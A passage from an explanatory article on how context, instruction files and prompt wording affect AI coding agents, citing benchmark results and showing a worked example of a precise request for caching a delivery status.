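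Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. It told the agent to follow the existing code where the code and the documentation disagree, and to report each conflict. The agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, passed the tests in every run and no longer rewrote existing modules.

The sentence suits projects with neglected instruction files, but it could cause harm during a planned migration. A team that is moving from `print` to logging may write the new rule first and change the old code gradually. An agent that always follows existing code would keep adding `print`. The study doesn't cover this case, because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. A team could state in the file that the old convention is being replaced and that new code must follow the new one.

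The experiment is also the best evidence here that project rules change the code an agent writes. If agents follow an outdated rule nine times out of ten, they will probably follow a current one at least as often.

### When more context makes things worse

A large context window doesn't guarantee that the model can use everything in it. In OpenAI's Graphwalks test, the model gets an input filled with the links of a network and has to trace them outward from a starting point. GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens but only 21.4% with inputs between 256,000 and one million. On a version that sounds easier, where the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one, its score fell from 89.8% to 32.4%.

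Tracing calls through a codebase is a similar task, although code has meaningful names and a folder structure to guide the search. The longer inputs presumably also contain larger networks, so harder questions may explain some of the drop. Still, a drop of more than 70 points is a strong reason not to send a whole codebase when a few files would do. The shorter limit, 128,000 tokens, is roughly 13,000 lines of code. In Codex, GPT-5.4 requests above 272,000 tokens also count double against a customer's usage limit.

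Irrelevant text can make a model's output worse well before the context window is full. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on translating code between programming languages, in which correctness was highest with a few examples and fell as the researchers added many more, even though they all fitted in the window.

Extra structure can also cause problems. Yang and colleagues asked agents to build entire projects, first from a list of requirements and then with the original folders, files and interfaces as well. With the structure, Claude Code completed 18 of 58 projects correctly instead of 13, but at twice the cost. Fewer of its projects built at all, 36 instead of 43, probably because its code had to match the interfaces it was given.

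### How much the wording matters

Rewording a prompt helps most when it adds information. In IDE-Bench, Mateega and colleagues found many near misses, in which a model had the main logic right but failed a few tests, most likely because of the output format or an unstated edge case. On one document translator task, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 92.3% of the tests but never all of them in five attempts. Adding a sentence to the prompt about the exact format might have been enough to pass them all, but the researchers didn't try this.

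A sample input and output can specify a format more reliably than a description. But examples can also mislead a model. In the vulnerability study described earlier, adding two or three examples to the prompt lowered the score of the general Qwen2.5 7B model by about a third.

Asking a model to reason step by step was one of the best-known early prompting techniques. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Reasoning models now do this without being asked, so the instruction may add nothing and can even make the results worse. On GitChameleon 2.0, it helped Llama 3.1, which isn't a reasoning model, but hurt OpenAI's o1, which is. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the difference between them is a good reason to retest old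 prompts after changing models.

A prompt that lists particular checks gives the model things to look for. In the study of library updates by Ashik and colleagues, such a list helped more than a general request to reason, but most of the models tested were small and old.

Many prompts begin by assigning a role, such as "You are a senior Python engineer". Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles on factual questions in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024) and found that they didn't improve accuracy overall. Programming could be different, but a job title gives the model no information about the project, so a specific requirement such as "Keep this compatible with Python 3.9" is more useful.

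Clarifying questions are more promising because they bring in information that only the requester has. In *ClarifyGPT* (2023), Mu and colleagues had GPT-4 detect ambiguous programming problems and ask about them. With answers from ten people, its score on short Python problems rose from 71% to 81%. This early result comes from a model that didn't reason before answering, and it doesn't show how much questions help an agent that can look things up in the repository. Questions also interrupt people, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to answer them. In that case, the requester can ask the agent beforehand to list its assumptions at the end, so a reviewer can check them first.

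### From a vague request to a good one

Suppose the online shop from the previous section now shows each order's delivery status, and a developer asks an agent to "make the delivery status faster". The agent could give up on the courier's system sooner, which would show more customers an apology. It could load the status after the rest of the page, or install a new caching package. All of these make something faster. A better request might be:

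> The order page takes up to six seconds because it requests the status from the courier on every visit. Most customers reload the page several times. Change `get_delivery_status` in `shop/delivery.py` to reuse a status for five minutes. Use the cache the way `get_exchange_rate` in `shop/rates.py` does. Don't add a package or change `get_json`. If the courier's system is down, return the last known status, and raise `ServiceError` only if there isn't one. Add a test that checks that two visits within five minutes make only one call to the courier, then run all the delivery tests.

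| Addition | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Customers reload the page | Repeat visits matter most, so storing the status is a suitable solution |
| The function and its file | Where to make the change |
| Five minutes | How out of date a status may be |
| `get_exchange_rate` | Which cache to use, and how |
| No new package, no change to `get_json` | What has to stay as it is |
| The last known status, then `ServiceError` | What customers see when the courier's system is down |
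| The new test | How the agent and the reviewer can tell that it works |

An agent that is told the reason for the change can point out when the change doesn't suit its purpose. For example, if most customers looked at the page only once, storing the status would hardly help them, and loading it after the rest of the page would be better.

A capable agent could find the function by itself, and perhaps the cache, but not the five-minute limit, because that is a decision about customers that nobody has written down. A developer in a hurry should therefore state the decisions first and let the agent find the files.

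### Compared with the choice of model

Comparing the effect of context with the gap between specialised and general models requires measuring both on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues tested only general models, so the 23 points that GPT-5.4 gained from RepoCoder can't be compared with that gap.

The best comparison is in GitChameleon 2.0, where codex-mini, a specialised model, and o4-mini, the general model it is based on, finished one problem apart. Giving other models documentation raised their scores by 3 to 17 points. Giving them an error message raised scores by 11 to 34 points, but the message also revealed part of the answer. The effects were smaller in the Next.js tests, where the specialised GPT-5.3-Codex and the general GPT-5.4 tied without documentation and gained 7 and 3 points respectively with it.

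Gaps between models can also be large. In IDE-Bench, GPT-5.2 solved 85.0% of the 80 tasks at the first attempt, while the specialised GPT-5.1 Codex Max solved 73.8%. The two models come from different generations, so specialisation may not explain the gap. Mateega and colleagues also didn't vary the context. A team can measure how both the choice of model and the context affect results on its own code by giving two models the same past changes to make, once as a bare request and once with the relevant files, rules and tests.
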